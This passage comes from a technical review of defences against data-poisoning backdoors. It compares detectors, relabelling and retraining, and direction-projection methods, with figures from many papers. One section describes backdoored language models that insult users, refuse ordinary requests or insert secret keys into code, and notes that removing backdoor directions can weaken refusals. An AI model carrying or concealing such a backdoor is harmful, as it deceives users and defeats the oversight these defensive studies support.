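How well the method works depends on how much useful information CLIP provides about the images. Xu and colleagues tried three attacks on each of 17 datasets. The defence failed completely in one case, leaving attack success at 100%. That attack used subtle changes in colour levels as its trigger on photographs of house numbers. CLIP classified only 13.4% of these images correctly, when guessing among ten digits would give 10%. But the defence can work even when CLIP's accuracy is low. After the researchers added random noise to CLIP's outputs, its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was only 7.5%, yet attack success stayed at or below 5%. An accuracy of 7.5% is still 15 times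 what guessing among 200 classes would give, so the noisy outputs still contained some useful information.

### Comparing suspects with clean samples

A clean reference set can also guide training. The detector ASSET trains a model to behave in opposite ways on the reference set and the suspect data. Clean samples in the suspect data resemble the reference set, so the two training objectives should largely cancel out for them. Poisoned samples have no counterpart in the reference set, so only one objective affects them strongly.

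SCR instead uses its reference set, 30 clean samples per class, after ordinary training. It takes the residuals described in the previous section and looks for a shift that many of them share:

1. For each class, fit two bell curves of equal, fixed width to the residuals. One is centred at zero, and the other is centred at a vector u that the method estimates.
2. Divide the length of u by the square root of the number of dimensions, and compare the result across classes. Flag a class if its value exceeds the median by more than ten median absolute deviations.
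3. In each flagged class, score every sample by the position of its residual along u.
4. Reconstruct each clean reference sample from the others in its class and score it in the same way. Use these scores to set a threshold that a clean sample should exceed about 1% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested each part of SCR by removing or replacing it. When they scored samples by the length of the residual instead of its position along u, the share of poison found on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.9% to 16.0%. Replacing the individual reconstructions with the average of the clean samples lowered the share to 77.5%. Without step 2, SCR still found the poison but flagged 47% to 63% of clean samples across the three datasets, because u can fit accidental patterns in a clean class. With step 2, SCR flagged no class in any of the three unpoisoned datasets.

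SCR found at least 98.2% of the poisoned samples in every attack, including those on CIFAR-100 in which they outnumber the target class's clean samples by five to one. Its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 2.0%, but the target class lost a larger share of its clean samples. Against TaCT, SCR flagged 5.9% of the clean samples, or about 2,900 images. If all of these were in the target class, SCR discarded more than half of that class's 5,000 clean images.

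The reference set is also large when there are many classes. At 30 images per class, it contains 300 images for CIFAR-10, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, and each of the last two is 6% of the size of the training set. Detection improved as Yang and colleagues increased the number of images per class from three, then levelled off at around 30. Their class test assumes a single target class, since several targets could raise the median.

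### What each method needs

Loss-based methods can work even when most of the target class is poisoned, because they don't treat the class average as clean. But they need control over training, whereas the spectral methods need only the data and a normally trained network. Loss-based methods may also be worse at detecting rare poison. SPECTRE found nearly all the poisoned samples in a single-pixel attack that poisoned only 0.25% of CIFAR-10. ABL found 2% of the poisoned samples in the patch attack at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, although the two experiments used different triggers and networks.

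| Method | Trusted reference | What must be true of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Plain spectral method | None | A minority of its class, with a distant mean |
| SPECTRE | None | A minority of its class that stands out after whitening |
| PiDAn | Clean images for centring | A minority of its class, outside the class's main directions |
| ABL | None | Learned earlier than clean samples |
| HARVEY | None | Mostly in the low-loss half after initial training |
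| CLIP-guided defence | A public model | Mislabelled in a way CLIP can recognise, or learned early |
| SCR | 30 clean samples per class | Shifts many residuals in the same direction, in one class |

### When the reference is contaminated

An attacker may also have tampered with the reference model. Xu and colleagues tested this by planting a patch backdoor in CLIP. In the hardest case, CLIP and the suspect dataset had the same trigger and target class, so CLIP would classify the poisoned images as the attacker had labelled them. The defence still reduced attack success to 0.1%, because the suspect network learned the patch early and so gave the poisoned images a low loss. The result is encouraging, but a patch is among the easiest triggers to learn. Xu and colleagues didn't combine a backdoored CLIP with cover samples or very rare poison, either of which could make the loss unreliable as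 well.

Contamination could do more damage to SCR. In the three-dimensional example from the previous section, four clean references left each poisoned sample with a residual of 0.8. If a single poisoned sample enters the reference set, SCR can give it nearly all the weight and reconstruct every other poisoned sample with a residual near zero. The defender therefore can't build the reference set by drawing samples at random from the suspect data. If 10% of a large class is poisoned, 30 random samples from it will all be clean only about 4% of the time. Checking the labels by eye would remove mislabelled samples, but clean-label poison with a faint trigger could pass.

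## How accurate must detection be for retraining to remove the backdoor?

Every detector misses some poisoned samples and flags some clean ones. How much these errors matter depends on how many poisoned samples remain and on whether the defender deletes the flagged samples, corrects their labels, or keeps the images and ignores the labels.

### Deleting or relabelling the suspects

The simplest option is to delete the flagged samples and train a new network from random weights. Continuing to train the old network may not be enough, because it has already learned the trigger and training on clean data does little to undo that. Retraining roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Detection can require less. Across all their experiments, Hayase and colleagues used about 100 GPU hours for training and retraining, and about 200 CPU core-hours for the defences.

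Deleting the flagged images also discards any useful information in them, so *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) relabels them instead. Its method, MeCa, trains a network to learn the backdoor but little else, and uses the samples this network misclassifies as its clean set. A new network learns from those samples and relabels each suspect image, and training then continues on the whole dataset.

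In tests on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the dataset poisoned, relabelling raised average clean accuracy over eight attacks from 84.3% to 86.7%. Attack success was already low and fell from 0.33% to 0.03%. An aeroplane image with the trigger and its correct label acts like a cover sample, since it teaches the network that the trigger doesn't mean "bird". Clean-label poison already has the correct label, but attack success still fell, from 2.6% to 0.2%. Pu and colleagues suggest that a network already trained on clean data is hard to backdoor. The accuracy gain may be smaller for a better-trained network. Without a defence, their networks had clean accuracies as low as 82.1%, while the same type of network exceeds 93% in the experiments below.

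### Keeping the images without their labels

*Semi-supervised learning* combines labelled and unlabelled images, using the network's own predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled ones. A triggered aeroplane is still a useful picture once the label "bird" is gone, and a clean image flagged by mistake loses only its label. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, use this idea in DBD, the earlier defence that Zhao and Wressnegger compared with HARVEY:

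1. Remove all the labels and train the main part of the network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. The alterations damage many triggers, and there are no labels to connect a trigger to the target class.
2. Freeze that part and train the final layers on the full dataset with its labels. A triggered aeroplane now lies near other aeroplanes, so the label "bird" fits it badly and its loss is high.
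3. Keep the labels of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss. Train the whole network on that half with labels and on the other half without them.

On CIFAR-10, DBD needed no clean reference set and nearly eliminated four attacks:

| Attack | Attack success, before / after | Clean accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% / 1.0% | 94.9% / 92.4% |
| Blended pattern | 98.3% / 1.7% | 94.1% / 92.2% |
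| Warp | 98.6% / 0.4% | 94.3% / 91.2% |
| Clean-label | 99.2% / 0.3% | 94.8% / 91.5% |

Huang and colleagues put the accuracy loss against mislabelled attacks at less than two percentage points, but in these figures it is 2.5 points for the patch and 3.1 for the warp.

They tested parts of the method separately on the patch attack. When they trained the main part of the network with labels in step 1, attack success stayed at 100%, probably because the poisoned images then had a low loss and kept their labels. Clean accuracy was 82.3% when they stopped after step 2, fell to 78.9% when they trained the final layers further on only the low-loss half, and reached 92.4% with the full method. Some of that gain comes from the unlabelled images, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect because the full method also retrains the whole network.

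In *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that DBD sometimes fails completely. On CIFAR-10, an attack that varies its trigger from image to image still succeeded 100% of the time. They attribute this failure to step 2, which trains the final layers on all the poisoned labels. If the network learns the backdoor there, its own predictions can reinforce it in step 3.

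Their alternative, adaptive splitting (ASD), starts with only ten clean images per class as its labelled pool and treats the suspect dataset as unlabelled. For the first 60 epochs, it gradually adds the images with the lowest loss in each class to the pool. It then keeps the labels of the lowest-loss half of the whole dataset, regardless of class.

This leaves out many difficult clean images, because their loss is as high as that of the poisoned ones. From epoch 90, ASD therefore makes a temporary copy of the network and trains it for one epoch on every image with its label. The copy learns the trigger quickly, so its loss falls much more on poisoned images than on difficult clean ones. ASD adds the images whose loss fell least to the labelled pool and discards the copy.

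Gao and colleagues compared the methods on six attacks. The table gives averages for CIFAR-10, with training times converted to hours:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.2% | 99.4% | – |
| ABL | 88.7% | 2.1% | 0.9 hours |
| DBD | 91.5% | 17.0% | 12.7 hours |
| ASD | 93.3% | 1.1% | 2.8 hours |

ABL, which isolates a few samples and unlearns them, is the fastest. On a subset of ImageNet, DBD took 62 hours and ASD took 7.5. But the researchers chose ABL's best settings for each attack, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the attack.

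ASD depends heavily on its 100 starting images. With up to three poisoned images among them, attack success stayed below 5% in the four attacks tested. With four, it rose to 99.9% for a blended pattern and 98.9% for a clean-label attack. Those four images all have the target label, so they make up a large part of that class's starting pool and probably help other poisoned images enter the pool. A defender without trusted images from the dataset may be able to use images from another one. With 100 ImageNet images as the starting point for CIFAR-10, attack success was at most 3.5% and clean accuracy was at least 92.1%.

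### How many poisoned samples can remain?

Hayase and colleagues found that their single-pixel attack succeeded 33.1% of the time with 62 poisoned images and 7.5% with 31, and disappeared only at 15. If a class has 5,000 clean images and 250 poisoned ones, a detector must therefore catch at least 235 of the poisoned images, or 94%, for retraining to remove the backdoor. Hayase and colleagues say that the attack becomes ineffective at around 64 poisoned images, which suggests that catching 186, or 74%, would be enough, but the 33.1% success rate at 62 shows that this threshold is too lenient.

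The required percentage depends on the number of poisoned images at the start:

| Poisoned images | Must catch to leave 64 | Must catch to leave 31 | Must catch to leave 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 61 (49%) | 94 (75%) | 110 (88%) |
| 250 | 186 (74%) | 219 (88%) | 235 (94%) |
| 500 | 436 (87%) | 469 (94%) | 485 (97%) |
| 2,500 | 2,436 (97%) | 2,469 (98.8%) | 2,485 (99.4%) |

A detector that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned images misses 250, enough for the pixel attack to succeed 89% of the time. A detector that catches only 75% of 125 misses about 31, and the attack barely works with that few. A true positive rate is therefore little help in judging safety unless the number of missed samples is also reported.

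Other attacks remain effective with fewer images than the pixel attack. Hayase and colleagues also tested a faint wave pattern and a clean-label attack that makes small pixel changes before adding a patch:

| Poisoned images | One pixel | Wave pattern | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 62.7% | 91.2% | 84.3% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 31.8% | 5.1% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

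Retraining with 62 poisoned images left in would fail badly against the wave pattern or the clean-label attack. Since the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, 15 is a more sensible target than 64 on this dataset, though that figure comes from a handful of attacks with one training run each.

These figures describe fresh sets of poisoned images, and the ones that escape a detector may be less potent. When attackers spread 500 poisoned images over three trigger pixels, SPECTRE missed many of them for some pairs of classes. The missed images often did less damage than a fresh set of 125:

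| Source and target | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Attack success with a fresh set of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, "truck" | 126 | 57.6% | 86.8% |
| Dog, "cat" | 100 | 14.6% | 53.3% |
| Frog, "bird" | 200 | 4.8% | 20.8% |
| Ship, "frog" | 72 | 0.6% | 91.8% |

A likely reason is that the network relies less on the trigger in the images that SPECTRE misses, which would make them both harder to detect and less harmful. This could also help explain why the attack succeeded only 2% of the time when Tran and colleagues left 57 triggered aeroplanes in the "bird" class. But the first row shows that a defender can't rely on the missed images being less harmful.

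### When deletion strengthens the backdoor

Deleting the wrong samples can make an attack more successful. When the plain spectral method removed only genuine deer images, the pixel attack's success rate rose from 63% to 83% after retraining, though results for other pairs of classes suggest that much of this rise was chance. In eight of the nine other pairs, the method caught at most 15 of 125 poisoned images, yet attack success after retraining rose by at most half a percentage point and usually fell.

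Retraining can produce very different results from almost the same poisoned images, so a defender shouldn't conclude much from a single run. With 125 deer images labelled "automobile" and three trigger pixels, attack success was 53.6% without a defence. The spectral method and SPECTRE removed none of the poisoned images, and a clustering method removed four. After retraining, attack success was 65.7% with the spectral method, 34.6% with SPECTRE and 82.2% with clustering.

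Two kinds of mistaken deletion could strengthen a backdoor more reliably. If poison makes up most of the target class, a detector that always removes the minority deletes the genuine images, and the network then learns the class from poison. In an attack such as TaCT, a detector might also remove the cover samples but miss the poisoned samples. Cover samples restrict the trigger to one source class, so deleting them could make the trigger work on many more images.

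### The cost of false alarms

At a false positive rate of 10%, a defender discards 500 of the 5,000 clean images in a class to find 250 poisoned ones. If the same rate applies to all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the defender discards 5,000 clean images, and fewer than 5% of the discarded images are poisoned.

The problem also arises when a detector judges whole classes. With a 5% false-alarm rate, like PiDAn's on traffic signs, a detector wrongly flags about two of 42 clean classes on average. If the errors are independent, there is an 88% chance of at least one false alarm.

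Losing clean images may be tolerable when the dataset is large. Tran and colleagues deleted up to 15% of each CIFAR-10 class with almost no effect on clean accuracy. The loss matters more when the deleted images are unusual ones that the network needs. When Gao and colleagues left out the stage of ASD that restores labels to difficult clean images, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

Clean accuracy may also fall more on small datasets, but the evidence is unclear. On Imagenette, which has 9,469 training images, average clean accuracy was 94.1% without a defence and 70.2% with MeCa. Pu and colleagues attribute the drop to the dataset's size, since losing even a little data could affect training. But fine-tuning on clean images, which deletes no data, gave 68.1% in the same tests, so lost data can't be the whole explanation.

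### Choosing how much to remove

Methods that only rank samples need a deletion budget, usually 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned samples that the defender thinks likely. Suppose the true number is 250. A defender who assumes at most 100 removes 150 samples from the class, so even a perfect ranking leaves 100 poisoned samples. A defender who assumes at most 500 removes 750, which can include all 250 poisoned samples along with 500 clean ones.

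Overestimating the number of poisoned images is therefore safer if the ranking is good and the dataset can spare the extra images. The plain spectral method discards ten times as many images as SPECTRE because it cleans every CIFAR-10 class, while SPECTRE cleans only one.

Other methods do not estimate the poisoning rate. DBD always removes half of the labels and worked against attacks that poisoned up to 20% of the dataset. MeCa splits the data based on its backdoored network's predictions. Severi and colleagues normally accept 80% of their clusters. They also tested a variant that discards clusters based on sharp drops in error. For network traffic, this variant raised the F1 score by up to 11 percentage points because it discarded less genuine data.

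If the dataset contains no poison, a fixed removal budget discards the same amount of data, all of it clean, and the defender runs detection and retraining for no benefit. MeCa's clean accuracy on an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 was 86.0%, compared with 87.9% for ordinary training. A test that can identify a class or a whole dataset as clean avoids this unnecessary removal and retraining, but it may also misclassify a poisoned one as clean.

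### Does a second round help?

Tran et al. and Hayase et al. each report a single round of deletion and retraining. A second round could catch poisoned samples that the first one missed, but only if the new network still represents them differently from clean ones. In the pixel attack, the plain spectral method caught 103 of 250 poisoned images but none when there were only 125. A second round might therefore find very few of the 147 that the first one left, while deleting hundreds more clean images from every class. A second round is more likely to work with SPECTRE, which can detect much smaller groups of poisoned samples.

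There is more evidence for sorting the samples repeatedly during training. ASD updates its labelled pool at every epoch and never deletes an image, so it can correct earlier mistakes. But the pool has to grow slowly at first. When Gao and colleagues enlarged it too quickly, many poisoned samples entered and the defence failed, especially against warping and clean-label attacks. When they added ASD's method for recovering difficult images to the last stage of DBD, that stage needed 25 epochs instead of 190, with clean accuracy above 91% and attack success below 4%.

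## Can a backdoor be removed without finding the poisoned samples?

A defender who has only the trained network can't delete poisoned samples from its training data, but can still edit the network. The experiments on vision transformers suggest that a trigger works mainly by shifting representations along one direction. If so, removing that direction should disable the backdoor.

Let r be an arrow of length one along the trigger's direction. Projection removes that direction from a representation h:

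h′ = h − r(r · h) = (I − rrᵀ)h.

The network would have to do this for every input. Alternatively, the defender can edit the weights once. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the defender replaces W with

W′ = W − rrᵀW.

Since rᵀW′ = 0, the layer's output has no component along r for any input. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total, so the defender has to edit every matrix that contributes to that total.

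Projecting out r removes everything a representation contains along that direction, including information from ordinary images. If the network also uses r to recognise birds, the edit will make it worse at recognising them. Finding r is also difficult.

### When the defender already has the trigger

Karayalçin and colleagues used their average trigger shift as r and removed it from the weights of their 33 vision transformers:

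| Dataset | Networks | Attack success, before / after | Triggered images classified correctly afterwards | Clean accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% / 0.3% | 84.6% | 95.4% / 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% / 15.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% / 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% / 1.3% | 56.4% | 70.7% / 70.4% |

The average for CIFAR-100 is high because a blended pattern survived the edit. Every other attack fell below 5%. Some triggered images were still misclassified, though no longer as the target class, partly because the trigger distorts the picture. The researchers don't present this as a defence, since a real defender wouldn't know the trigger.

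Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, subtract the average shift that a trigger causes in a network's internal representation while the network is running, without changing its weights. They want to recover the right answer because a car can't simply refuse to classify a traffic sign with a suspicious sticker. Using 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, they tried the correction at five depths in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In more than half of the combinations of attack, dataset and network, correcting at the best depth brought accuracy on triggered images to within 1% of clean accuracy. The worst result was 84.1%, against a clean accuracy of 97.5%, for a trigger that varies from image to image.

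The best depth for the correction depended on the attack. For a trigger that warps the image, the correction worked best at the third of the five depths and poorly at the first two. Ahlers and colleagues also describe a version for an unknown trigger. It combines the difference between the average representations of a poisoned set and a clean set with the change caused by blurring or otherwise corrupting the poisoned images, since corruption should damage the trigger more than the object in the picture. The defender still needs a set of images known to contain the trigger.

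In language models, removing a backdoor direction can have a more serious side effect, because it may also weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests. Earlier research found that these refusals depend strongly on a single direction in the model's activations, and that removing this direction suppresses them. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, found that the backdoor direction overlaps substantially with directions that govern refusal. They planted backdoors in two small language models, Gemma and Qwen. When a prompt contained the trigger, the models insulted the user, refused an ordinary request or inserted a secret key into computer code.

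Their method, NEEDLE, gets the backdoor direction b from the difference between average activations on triggered and ordinary responses. It also estimates four directions associated with refusal, which form the columns of a matrix R. The part of b outside the refusal subspace is u = (I − RRᵀ)b, and the edit is

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

This edit removes the output along b, because bᵀu = ‖u‖², and leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged, because Rᵀu = 0. It changes W more than plain projection does. If only a fifth of b's length lies outside the refusal subspace, the change is five times as large. If b lies entirely inside the subspace, no such edit exists.

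NEEDLE edits the middle and later layers in order and corrects any drift in the refusal directions as it goes. On Gemma, with the backdoor that insults the user, preserving more of these directions reduced the harm:

| Edit | Attack success | Increase in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5% | 14.0 points |
| Preserve one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points |
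| Full method, preserving four | 3.0% | 5.8 points |

Across six attacks, NEEDLE reduced average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen. General ability fell by less than 1% on average. The hardest backdoor to remove made the model refuse ordinary requests, and its success rate on Qwen was still as high as 15.5% after treatment. This backdoor produces refusals, which the method tries to preserve.

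Kim and colleagues compare NEEDLE with a simpler method that also requires knowing the trigger. The simpler method inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and fine-tunes the model to answer them normally. Its average attack success was about 29% on Gemma and 30% on Qwen, almost all of it from the code backdoors. On the other four attacks, attack success was at most 1%, and the method usually did better than NEEDLE. The code comparison is uneven because NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, while the simpler method trained on general instructions.

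### Learning a filter from clean images

Other methods estimate the trigger's effect from clean data alone. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) inserts one small layer into the suspect network and freezes everything else. The paper compares the layer to an optical polarizer, which lets through only light waves of certain orientations. At each position in the image, the layer replaces each channel's activation with a weighted sum of all the channels' activations. It can learn a projection or another transformation of this kind.

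The original version of the method trains the layer on a small set of clean images by repeating three steps:

1. For each image, find the class that the filtered network ranks highest apart from the correct one. Treat this as a guess at the target class T.
2. Compute small changes to the image that push the network towards T. These stand in for the unknown trigger.
3. Adjust the new layer so that the network gives the altered image its correct label instead of T, while still classifying the original image correctly.

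The loss in step 3 includes the term −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the filtered network assigns to T on the altered image. This term grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Guessing a different target for each image lets the method handle backdoors with several targets. But Zhu and colleagues found that a wrong guess could leave the backdoor in place or make attack success fluctuate during training. Their newer version uses the original backdoored network's prediction as the guess, because a successful attack makes that network predict the target class. In the simplest form, the defender trains a separate filter for each class and, for every new input, uses the filter for the class that the unfiltered network predicts. With many classes, a single filter that receives the predicted class as an extra input is more efficient.

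*InstantForget* (Yu, 2026) compared the original polarizer on CIFAR-10 with three conventional methods for repairing a trained network. The polarizer worked best against both blended-pattern and warping triggers, but the warping trigger still succeeded 46.5% of the time. Small pixel changes may be a poor substitute for a trigger that moves parts of the image.

### The smallest shift into each class

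Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, skip the pixels and search the network's last representation. They reason that a trigger should produce a small shift there, since attackers keep triggers inconspicuous, yet the shift must be large enough to send almost any image to the target class. For each class k, they therefore look for the shortest vector s that, when added to every clean representation, makes the network choose k:

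minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ) · (xᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every clean sample i and every other class j.

Here xᵢ is a sample's representation, and wₖ and wⱼ are the weights that the last layer uses to score classes k and j. Software can solve this kind of problem exactly. With only two classes, the length of s is the largest deficit by which class k trails on any clean sample, divided by the length of wₖ − wⱼ. If the largest deficit is 6 and the length of wₖ − wⱼ is 2, the shortest shift is 3 units long.

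The target class should need an unusually short shift, because training on the backdoor pulls that class's boundary towards the clean images of other classes. Iwahana and colleagues express each shift's length in standard deviations from the average over all classes. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was −1.48 for a clean network and between −2.35 and −2.92 for networks with one of six backdoors, so a threshold of −2 identified every target class. On Tiny ImageNet, even a clean network reached −2.45, so they used −3.5. A defender would need clean networks trained on similar data to choose the threshold.

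The test also works best with a single target. If two of ten classes have equally short shifts, neither can score below −2, no matter how short the shifts are, because those shifts lower the average and raise the standard deviation.

Once the defender has the target class and its shift s, they can remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the network. They train it on clean images as usual, and also train it to assign the correct label when s is added to the images' representations. This required clean images equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. Average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 99.0% to 2.4% with almost no loss of accuracy.

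SAU, a rival method that never estimates the trigger's shift, stopped attacks better on the same networks, although the paper describes its own results as consistently superior. SAU finds altered images that fool the network both before and after repair, and trains the network to resist them. It reduced average attack success to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on traffic signs, though its clean accuracy was one to two percentage points lower. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues' method had lower attack success and higher clean accuracy than all its rivals.

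### Comparing a suspect update with a clean one

A defender can use a model's weights from before fine-tuning as an extra reference. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images or caption them. In these models, a small component called an adapter converts an image network's output into a form a language model can use. The attacker fine-tunes the adapter on poisoned data. The defender has the suspect weights W, the public weights W₀ from before fine-tuning, and a few clean samples.

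The method, OrthoPurify, applies the following steps to each weight matrix:

1. Fine-tune W₀ on 64 clean samples for eight steps. This produces an unfinished but clean update.
2. Compute the suspect update, ΔW = W − W₀, and find the ten input directions to which it responds most strongly. Do the same for the clean update.
3. Pair the directions in the two subspaces as closely as possible and measure the angle between each pair. Two planes that meet in a line, for example, have one angle of 0° and another equal to the tilt between them.
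4. Collect the suspect directions with an angle above 50° as the columns of a matrix D.
5. Replace W with W − ΔW DDᵀ.

If an input lies along one of the removed directions, the edited layer produces the same output as it did before fine-tuning. The rest of the update remains.

The threshold comes from an experiment with a fully trained clean model as the reference. For each of six attacks, most of the angles were below 30°, but one was above 70°. Removing the direction with that large angle eliminated the backdoor. Keeping only that direction gave a low attack success rate, so the backdoor also depended on what the adapter had learned for its ordinary task. A few steps of clean training identified almost the same direction as the fully trained clean model.

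OrthoPurify cut attack success to 0% in all 24 combinations of two models, two tasks and six attacks. Scores on ordinary inputs mostly stayed similar or improved, but one question-answering score fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. Fine-tuning on clean data was much less reliable, leaving attack success above 83% for five of the six attacks on one of the two captioning models. Several attacks still worked after OrthoPurify when the researchers compared only three directions.

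They also tested an attacker who keeps the poisoned update close to the clean subspace. The method still removed the backdoor, but they lowered the threshold from 50° to 20° for this test. They suggest that defenders use the lowest threshold that preserves ordinary performance. The method edits only what changed during fine-tuning, so no threshold would remove a backdoor that was already in W₀.

### Detecting the backdoor without the training data

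Sometimes a defender only needs to know whether to reject a network. Class subspace orthogonalisation, described earlier, searches for inputs that make a network favour each class while avoiding that class's natural features. Yang, Miller and Kesidis identified those features from ten clean images per class and tested the method by adding it to several existing detectors. One of these detectors finds the class that an input can make the network favour by the widest margin. On CIFAR-10, with a patch that sends one source class to one target, the addition raised the share of backdoored networks correctly diagnosed from 66% to 96%, and the share of clean networks correctly passed from 86% to 96%. For a warp, detection improved only from 0% to 20%. These tests used the lowest poisoning rates at which the attacks worked, and each figure comes from ten networks tested five times. The method assumes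 that a trigger differs from the target class's natural features. To challenge this assumption, the researchers also built triggers from pieces of a dog's face and made "dog" the target class, and detection remained at 90% or higher.

### When the right direction isn't enough

If projection fails, the obvious suspect is a poor estimate of the direction. Yu ruled this out by giving the defender 5,000 pairs of clean and triggered training images. The experiment used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned and three networks for each trigger. Yu found the main directions of the differences between paired representations, then projected them out just before the final layer. The search covered between 1 and 256 directions and both partial and complete removal. Completely removing one direction was the best choice for every trigger:

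| Trigger | Attack success after projection | Average logit gap | Triggered images whose prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 13.9% | −0.67 | 85.8% |
| Warp | 68.3% | 0.11 | 32.5% |
| Blended pattern | 88.8% | 0.44 | 11.8% |
| Wave pattern | 94.1% | 0.75 | 6.0% |

The *logit gap* in the third column measures whether the edit changes the scores enough to change the answer. A logit is the score that the final layer gives to a class, and the network chooses the class with the highest one. Let m be the target's lead over the next class before projection, δₜ the fall in the target's logit, and δₒ the rise in the highest logit among the other classes. The target loses if

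m − (δₜ + δₒ) < 0.

Suppose an aeroplane image with the trigger scores 9 for "bird" and 3 for "aeroplane", so m is 6. Its representation extends 2 units along the removed direction, and each unit adds 2 to the bird score, so projection lowers that score by 4, to 5. If projection also raises the aeroplane score by 1, to 4, the gap falls to 6 − (4 + 1) = 1 and the network still classifies the image as a bird. With a weaker trigger that gives "bird" a score of only 7, the same changes leave "bird" at 3 and "aeroplane" at 4, so the gap is −1 and the network classifies the image correctly.

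Yu reports a correlation of −0.98 between the gap and the share of predictions that changed. This is not very surprising, because the gap is the target's lead after projection, and it doesn't explain why that lead remains so large. One possible reason is that projection sets a representation's position along the direction to zero, while the same image without the trigger might have had a negative position. The bird score would then stay higher than it was before the attacker added the trigger.

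The removed direction was also nearly parallel to the weights that the final layer uses to recognise the target class, so enough of it must be removed to disable the backdoor without damaging recognition of that class. Yu also tried LEACE, an existing method that makes the smallest change needed to erase a concept from a representation. Given the same kind of paired data, LEACE left average attack success at 99.2%.

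These failures are compatible with the results on vision transformers, where the edits removed warps and most other triggers. Karayalçin and colleagues changed the weights throughout a transformer, whereas Yu edited only the last representation of a convolutional network. By that point, the trigger may already have affected much of what the network computes. The work by Ahlers and colleagues also suggests that whether a correction works can depend on the depth at which it is made.

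Yu's alternative, which doesn't use the trigger direction, measures how far each representation lies from the clean average after whitening with the clean covariance. If the distance is too large, it replaces the representation with the average for clean images outside the target class, so the defender has to know the target class. This reduced average attack success to 7.1%, though the warp attack still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%. Because every flagged image gets the same replacement, the network gives them all the same answer. A low attack success rate therefore means that the network no longer calls a triggered aeroplane a bird, but it still doesn't recognise it as an aeroplane.

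A defence that fully disables the original trigger may still leave the backdoor in place. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) found that after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to the level of random guessing, other triggers could still succeed more than 90% of the time.

### Removing a backdoor that nobody can detect

In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can, in some cases, plant a backdoor that no defender can detect without breaking standard cryptography. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

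Their proofs rely on assumptions about the correct answers, rather than about the trigger or the model. In the simplest case, the correct answer is a number that depends almost linearly on n input values. The model gives good answers for most inputs, but the attacker may have corrupted its answer for the particular input x* that the defender cares about. Asking the model about inputs close to x* isn't safe either, because the attacker could have corrupted that whole neighbourhood. The defender instead proceeds as follows:

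1. Pick a random point x from the whole range of possible inputs.
2. Pick another point x′ on the line that starts at x* and passes through x.
3. Ask the model for its answers at x and x′, draw a straight line through them, and extend it back to x*.
4. Repeat this many times with new random points and take the median result.

Suppose the correct output at x* is 5, but the backdoored model gives 50. The defender picks points 0.90 and 0.98 units away, where the model correctly outputs 6.80 and 6.96. The outputs rise by 0.16 over 0.08 units, a slope of 2, so extending the line back to x* gives 6.80 − 0.90 × 2 = 5. If five repetitions, with small errors in the model's outputs, give 4.8, 5.1, 31, 4.9 and 5.0, the median is still 5.0, even though one of the random points evidently fell on a corrupted input and produced the 31.

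The attacker can't prevent this by corrupting a few chosen inputs, because the defender's queries are random. If the model is badly wrong on 5% of inputs, at most 10% of the query pairs contain such an error. With 11 independent repetitions, the chance that six or more pairs contain one is at most about 0.03%.

This calculation requires x′, considered on its own, to be as random as x. Goldwasser and colleagues derive the correct way to choose x′ along the line, which usually places it far from x*. Choosing it evenly along the line would place it near x* far too often. If x* is at the centre of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, the share of the ball's volume within distance r of x* is rⁿ. In 20 dimensions, less than one millionth of the volume lies within half the radius.

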